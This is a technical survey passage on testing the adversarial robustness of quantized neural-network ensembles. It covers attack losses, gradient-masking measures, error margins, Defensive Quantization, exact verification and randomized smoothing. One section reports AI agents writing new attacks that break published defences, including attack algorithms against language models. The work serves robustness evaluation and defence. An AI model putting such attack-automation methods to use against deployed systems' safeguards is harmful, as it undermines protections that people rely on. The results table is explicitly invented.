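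The ratio loss, called DLR, avoids saturation. In its basic form, with correct class y,

DLR = −(logit of y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the three highest logits are 30, 0 and −10 and the first belongs to the correct class, DLR is −30/40, or −0.75. Dividing all the logits by ten leaves the loss unchanged at −3/4, so large logits alone cannot make its gradient vanish.

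Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models. AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of them, and a version that used slightly more computation did so for all but one. For 13 models, accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack result.

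Quantized ensembles are difficult to test with AutoAttack. Three of its four attacks use gradients, and rounding the activations makes those gradients zero unless the evaluator has already added a straight-through estimator. Without one, Square Attack is the only usable attack, and it failed badly on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network.

AutoAttack's DLR loss is computed from logits, but an ensemble that averages probabilities has no combined logits. Applying the ratio to the averaged probabilities doesn't prevent vanishing gradients if each member's softmax is saturated, and a majority vote produces neither logits nor probabilities to use in the loss. Attacks designed for ensembles have shown that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of GAL and of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

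Even a good loss can have one term whose gradient overwhelms the other. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work on such "imbalanced gradients" in which an attack that handles the terms separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The problem resembles gradient domination in an ensemble.

APGD's automatic step size can also be a disadvantage. In Croce and Hein's comparison, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on most models, but the exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, on which PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. Large steps may also help with rounded activations because they cross more rounding boundaries, so PGD with a fixed 2ε step is worth adding to step 5.

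AutoAttack is also awkward for making transfer examples. Pintor and colleagues point out that when it fails on the surrogate, it returns the original image, even though the altered image might have fooled the target.

An evaluator needs to run AutoAttack on each member of the quantized ensemble, using straight-through gradients, and on a smooth version of the whole ensemble. The evaluator then tests all the resulting images on the quantized ensemble itself.

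### Measuring masking directly

Several researchers have tried to measure masking itself, which would be cheaper than running many attacks. Li and colleagues use the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss by following the current gradient. For an L∞ limit, with original image x, attacked image xₖ and gradient g at xₖ, it equals

FOSC = ε · (sum of the absolute values of g) − (xₖ − x) · g

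The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is zero if every pixel has already moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. A large value means that the attack hasn't converged. In one study of networks with masked gradients, FOSC rose sharply during training while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. A quantized network with saturated logits or naively rounded activations would therefore get a perfect score even though the attack had made no progress. FOSC also depends on the scale of the logits, so comparing ensemble members requires rescaling their logits first.

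Li and colleagues' other measure is the average cosine similarity between the signs of the gradients at different steps of one attack. A low value means the attack keeps changing direction. In a quantized network, a low value could also come from errors in the straight-through estimator, which a different backward pass might reduce.

Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree and that the usual checklist is too crude to compare networks. One measure he proposes is the average size of the gradient. He expects it to be large in masked networks, because in the networks he studied the loss rose sharply near the image and then fell again. In binary networks with saturated logits, masking makes the gradient vanish instead, so a small average gradient doesn't show that a quantized network is unmasked.

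Another of his measures compares the gradient at the unaltered image with the direction in which PGD moves the image. This works only if PGD finds a good adversarial example, and with quantized members the evaluator is often still trying to establish whether it does.

Talluri's open-source testing tool computes FOSC before running compute-intensive attacks. He reports that 92% of the CIFAR-10 configurations it flagged had masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked configurations the tool missed, which matters more for ruling out masking.

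These measures are most useful for diagnosing an attack that has failed. If the score is bad, the evaluator needs to fix the gradient, and the attacks are still necessary even if the score is good. Pintor and colleagues make the same point about their own indicators, comparing them to software tests, which can find bugs but can't show that none remain.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. A year later, Yao and colleagues built a search tool that could combine known attacks and losses, but only from a fixed set of options.

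AI agents can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. Tramèr and Carlini, who both worked on the 2020 paper, later helped build AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents do this. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return the images with changes no larger than a fixed limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the original value.

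Carlini and colleagues divided attacking a defence into four tasks for an agent: getting the defence to classify an image, making it differentiable, running FGSM, and running an iterative attack. In an early version of the benchmark, the best agent on real defences, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. It often failed at components with no obvious derivative, and it never found the right fix when a gradient existed but didn't help the attack. These are the two main difficulties with quantized networks.

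The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have appeared since, so agents can probably break more than 37% of the real defences now.

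In work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing defences.

These results weaken the 2020 claim. A fixed list of attacks is still not enough, but software can now do at least part of the work of adapting attacks to a defense. For a quantized ensemble, an agent is easy to add as an extra attacker, and a separate program can easily verify its successes. A failed attempt is weak evidence of robustness, especially if the agent had trouble getting useful gradients.

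The benchmark's threshold is also too lenient to measure robustness. An agent that lowers accuracy from 90% to 44% has broken the defence by that standard, but masking may still account for the remaining 44%.

### Reporting the results

The number of test images limits how precise the result can be. For accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

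At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points for 100 images, ±3 for 1,000 and ±1 for 10,000. This margin covers only the random choice of test images, and testing more images does not reduce the error from a weak attack.

Two attacks can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap, because they run on the same images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, attack A fools the ensemble on 30 where B fails, and B fools it on 10 where A fails. The ensemble's accuracy is then 2 points lower under A than under B, and the margin of error for that difference is about 1.2 points. More importantly, the 10 images where only B succeeded prove, without any statistical test, that A missed adversarial examples.

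The table below shows what a full report might look like, with invented numbers throughout. The hypothetical ensemble has a 32-bit, a 4-bit and a 2-bit member, none of them adversarially trained, and classifies 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by majority vote. Values are percent accuracy at ε = 8/255, except in the last row. Rows two to six show the same gradient attack, strengthened one change at a time. Each entry in the last column combines the ensemble results down to that row.

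| Attack (invented results) | 32-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | Ensemble | Worst case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.0 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2 | 6.1 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| Best of three backward passes | – | 4.8 | 24.9 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| Scaled logits | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Loss for pairs of members | – | – | – | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 500 steps, ten restarts | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
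| Square Attack | 0.8 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 3.8 |
| Boundary attack | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Transferred examples | 30.1 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 3.5 |
| All attacks at ε = 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The 2-bit member's 31.4% accuracy under attack is the first suspicious result, because that member has no defence and the 32-bit member has almost no accuracy left. Scaling the logits removes most of the difference, which suggests that the softmax was saturated. The first PGD attack overestimated the ensemble's robustness by at least 34 points, but comparing it with transferred examples would not have revealed this, because they left the ensemble with 39.6% accuracy, more than the PGD attack did.

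The evaluator could report a robust accuracy of at most 3.5%, with a sampling error of about 1.1 points. Even this is probably too high, because the last increase in steps and restarts still cut accuracy by more than 2 points, and the Boundary attack succeeded on three images that had survived every earlier attack.

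## Is any robustness left in quantized networks after strong attacks?

PGD++ reduced the accuracy of Gupta and Ajanthan's ordinarily trained binary networks to about 0% on CIFAR-10. They also attacked ResNet-18s that they had trained on PGD examples, and those stayed much more accurate. The table gives the percent accuracy of these ResNet-18s at ε = 8/255. The three binary networks in the table have 1-bit weights and full-precision activations, and differ in the method used to binarize the weights during training. The Brendel-Bethge attack is a gradient-based relative of the Boundary attack.

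| Network | PGD | Brendel-Bethge | PGD++ (NJS) | PGD++ (HNS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73 | 48.43 | 47.17 | 48.54 |
| 1-bit weights, BC | 41.29 | 40.14 | 39.35 | 39.34 |
| 1-bit weights, GD-tanh | 42.77 | 42.94 | 42.14 | 42.30 |
| 1-bit weights, MD-tanh-S | 41.34 | 40.69 | 40.76 | 40.67 |

Scaling the logits lowered the accuracy under attack of an ordinarily trained binary ResNet-18 by 27 points, but lowered that of these networks by at most 2, so saturation had barely inflated their measured robustness. Square Attack left the MD-tanh-S network with 46.67% accuracy, so it was weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected when gradients are informative. True robust accuracy is probably a little lower than the table's figures, because they don't combine the attacks image by image.

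The robustness comes from the adversarial training, and binarizing the weights reduces it by 5 to 8 points. But the binary networks need only about 1/32 of the storage. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, which take up 1.4 megabytes at one bit each. A standard full-precision ResNet-20 takes up slightly less, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's adversarially trained one had 45.7% accuracy under PGD at the same limit. Their training also gave a full-precision ResNet-18 about 3 points more than Gupta and Ajanthan's did. After allowing for that difference, a large binarized network and a small full-precision one that need similar storage are about equally robust.

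Rounding only the activations seems to reduce robustness less. Lin and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 lost under 2 points with 2-bit ReLU6 activations (their tanh version scored higher only because of masked gradients). At 8 bits, quantization has hardly any effect in either direction. When Rehman and Shafique reversed the transfer test on their EEG classifier, examples made on the 8-bit versions worked on the 32-bit one almost exactly as well as direct attacks did.

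In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, 2- and 4-bit networks were more accurate than full-precision ones at small ε under FGSM, PGD, MIM and AutoAttack, but lost accuracy faster as ε grew. The paper's explanation is that low precision distorts the gradients, which would be a reason to distrust the attacks rather than evidence that the networks are robust.

### Defensive Quantization

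Lin and colleagues wanted to know why rounding the input helps against small changes while rounding inside the network doesn't. They ran 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions through a Wide ResNet and measured how far the attack moved the activations after the first convolutional layer, relative to the size of the activations. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance for ε up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ε, because larger changes push more activations over a rounding boundary.

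The change also grows as it passes through the layers, so a perturbation that is at first small enough for rounding to erase can be large a few layers later, where rounding enlarges it further. In a VGG-16, this growth was steeper with fewer bits.

Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, tries to keep the change small throughout. It relies on a bound for the network's Lipschitz constant:

Lip(network) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer L)

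Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 could enlarge a change 58-fold, while ten layers with a constant of 1 could not enlarge it at all. For a layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W. Computing this at every training step is too slow, so they add a penalty that is zero when all the singular values are 1:

loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The bound doesn't cover the rounding steps. Two activations on either side of a rounding threshold can be arbitrarily close and still end up a whole level apart, so rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. The penalty discourages amplification but gives no guarantee. The method also assumes floating-point weights, as Gupta and Ajanthan point out, so it doesn't reduce the storage the weights need.

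Under FGSM at 8/255, the penalty with β = 0.001 raised the full-precision network's accuracy from 39% to 49%. Networks with 1- to 5-bit activations scored 50% to 52%, so rounding added at most 3 points to the 10 gained from the penalty. The penalty also raised accuracy on unaltered images with 1-bit activations from 42% to 96%, which made very coarse rounding usable.

PGD was a harder test. The next table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The transferred examples were made on a separately trained VGG-16. The rows with Defensive Quantization (DQ) use 1-bit activations. R+FGSM is FGSM with a random first step.

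| Training | No attack | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 1 | 64 |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9 | 4 | 50 |
| On R+FGSM examples | 91.6 | 43 | 91 |
| On R+FGSM examples + DQ | 94.0 | 50 | 92 |
| On PGD examples | 86.6 | 44 | 83 |
| On PGD examples + DQ | 87.5 | 50 | 86 |

Without adversarial training, Defensive Quantization provides almost no protection against PGD, and it makes transferred PGD examples more effective (50% versus 64%). This contradicts Lin and colleagues' statement that the method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks.

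With adversarial training, the method adds 6 or 7 points under direct attack. The networks without the method appear to be full-precision, so the gain combines the effects of the penalty and the rounding. The FGSM results suggest that most of the gain comes from the penalty.

The 50% may also be too high. At this limit, PGD took ten steps of 1/255, so a pixel that started more than 2/255 on the wrong side of its original value could not reach the opposite limit. Lin and colleagues cite the similar trends under direct and transferred attacks as evidence against masking, but that comparison can miss a lot of masking in quantized networks. Gupta and Ajanthan discuss Defensive Quantization, but they attacked networks that used other methods. It is unclear whether anyone has since designed an attack for Defensive Quantization. An obvious attack would run for several hundred steps, rescale the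 logits and try several slopes for the 1-bit activations.

### Exact proofs for small networks

Certification proves that no allowed change to an input alters the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and masked gradients can't inflate it. The proof has to cover the quantized network itself. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that a floating-point network with proven robustness can become vulnerable after rounding.

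One-bit networks are well suited to exact proofs. A unit with 1-bit inputs and weights checks whether enough of its inputs have the right value, which is a logical condition. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) writes a whole network as one logical formula. A solver then either finds an allowed image that the network misclassifies or proves that none exists, without using gradients.

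*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made exact verification much faster. Its solver directly handles conditions of the form "at most b of these are true", and its training method produces networks with many zero weights and low values of b. The paper compares its CIFAR-10 results with published results for full-precision networks of the same design. "Undecided" is the share of images on which the solver ran out of time.

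| Limit | Network | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | Proven (%) | Undecided (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small, 1-bit | 46.6 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2/255 | Small, full precision | 61.1 | 49.9 | 45.9 | 1.9 | 66 |
| 2/255 | Large, 1-bit | 47.4 | 38.2 | 30.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2/255 | Large, full precision | 61.4 | 50.6 | 41.4 | 9.6 | 366 |
| 8/255 | Small, 1-bit | 37.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 0 | 0.03 |
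| 8/255 | Small, full precision | 40.5 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 8/255 | Large, 1-bit | 35.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 8/255 | Large, full precision | 42.8 | 28.7 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 422 |

At 2/255 the binary networks are clearly less robust. At 8/255 the large binary network has the higher proven accuracy, but the full-precision network's true accuracy could be anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%, so it is unclear which is more robust.

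The binary networks do better when networks are compared by storage. Judging from its layer sizes, the large binary network has about 2.5 million weights, which take 0.6 megabytes at two bits each to allow for the zeros. The small full-precision network takes about 0.9 megabytes. At 8/255 the two are about equally robust (22.6% against 20.3% to 22.7%), though the binary one is 5 points less accurate on unaltered images. At 2/255 the full-precision network is much more robust. Some of the binary networks' robustness may come from coarse rounding of the input, since Jia and Rinard round it in steps of 2ε.

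Exact proofs also show how much an attack can overestimate robustness. Jia and Rinard trained the large binary network on PGD examples at 8/255, replacing the gradient of the rounding step with different slopes on the backward pass. With the usual choice, which passes the gradient only between −1 and 1, accuracy under PGD was 22.8% but true robust accuracy was 11.1%. With the smooth slope of tanh, the figures were 25.0% and 14.7%. When they adjusted the steepness of the tanh curve each epoch to make PGD as strong as possible, the figures were 24.7% and 20.1%. The second network looks slightly more robust than the third under PGD, although its true robust accuracy is over 5 points lower.

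These speeds depend on training the network to suit the solver. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) tests a binarized CIFAR-10 network with perturbations limited to 0.2/255. One method took about 6 to 35 minutes per image and was often inconclusive, and another sometimes reached its one-hour time limit. But the second method found adversarial examples for at least 12 of the 22 correctly classified images, all with changes too small to store in an ordinary image file.

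For 8-bit networks, Lechner and colleagues replace each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it and calculate the resulting range of every later activation. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the image is safe. Otherwise, the method searches for an adversarial example with PGD. If that fails, it splits the input range in two and repeats the process on each half. The process must eventually end because a quantized input has finitely many values, but they limited it to 20 seconds per image.

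They certified 95.6% of MNIST and 59.8% of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, against changes of up to four brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, one training setting gave 30.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 22.4% certified accuracy, and another gave 83.1% and 0%. They attribute the problem to quantization, because the ranges calculated during training reach the ends of the 8-bit scale, where the gradient is zero.

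### A quantized ensemble with an exact answer

Jia and Rinard also verified an ensemble of their small and large binary networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The ensemble rejects an image unless both networks agree, so an attacker must find a single change that gives both the same wrong answer. Bernhard and colleagues never tested their agreement filter against such an attack, though the networks in Jia and Rinard's ensemble differ in size, not precision.

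| Target | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Images an attacker can get wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 94.3 | 33.6 |
| Large network | 96.4 | 22.4 |
| Both must agree | 93.3 | 17.2 |

Requiring the members to agree gives a real gain of 5 points over the large network alone. If the members failed independently, the last figure would be below 8%. Instead, an attacker who can fool the large network can usually fool both members at once.

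The gain also disappears if rejections count as errors. An attacker can prevent a correct answer by fooling only the small network, so the ensemble is guaranteed to be correct on at most 66.4% of images, compared with 77.6% for the large network alone.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, works on larger networks. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and p is a statistical lower limit on how often the most common answer occurs, the method certifies an L2 radius of

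R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which proved the first tight guarantee of this kind, makes no assumptions about the network's architecture. The method therefore also covers rounded activations and majority votes. For a CIFAR-10 image, a guarantee against every change of up to 8/255 per value requires a radius of about 1.74.

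Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted smoothing to 8-bit devices by drawing the noise from a discrete version of the Gaussian. With 100,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, their 8-bit ResNet-20 took 56 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 194 seconds for the full-precision version. The 8-bit network's certified accuracy was close to the full-precision network's, with small losses in a few cases. But their measure of certified accuracy excludes images on which the classifier abstains, so it gives higher values than the usual measure.

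Networks with lower bit-widths can also remain robust. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose a bit-width for each layer's weights and activations, with the average certified radius as the reward. In many cases the quantized network matched the original's accuracy and certified robustness with 1.5% of its operations. The paper compares ARQ with other ways of quantizing the same network, so it doesn't show how well a small full-precision network with equally few operations would do.

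The newest certified results for ensembles come from CEAR, a method by Sadig and colleagues that smooths five full-precision networks together. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, using the best noise level for each entry. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble.

| L2 radius | One network | SWEEN | CEAR, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 77 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 59 | 61 | 65 |
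| 0.5 | 38 | 46 | 51 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 1.75 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

CEAR takes about as long to run as SWEEN, so its gain of 2 to 6 points requires no extra compute, though picking the best of several variants slightly inflates that gain. Both ensembles take about five times as long as the single network (162 to 171 seconds against 33 for 10,000 images). Those times must be for ordinary predictions rather than certification, because the single network spends only about 3 milliseconds on each image. Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies at CEAR's speed would take about 27 minutes.

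The published numbers also contain at least one mistake. On TinyImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, but certified accuracy can't increase with the radius when the noise is the same.

Quantization could reduce these requirements. Five 6-bit members would take slightly less storage than one 32-bit network, and the same proof would apply to them. The results for single networks suggest quantized members might lose little certified accuracy, but CEAR's experiments don't include any.
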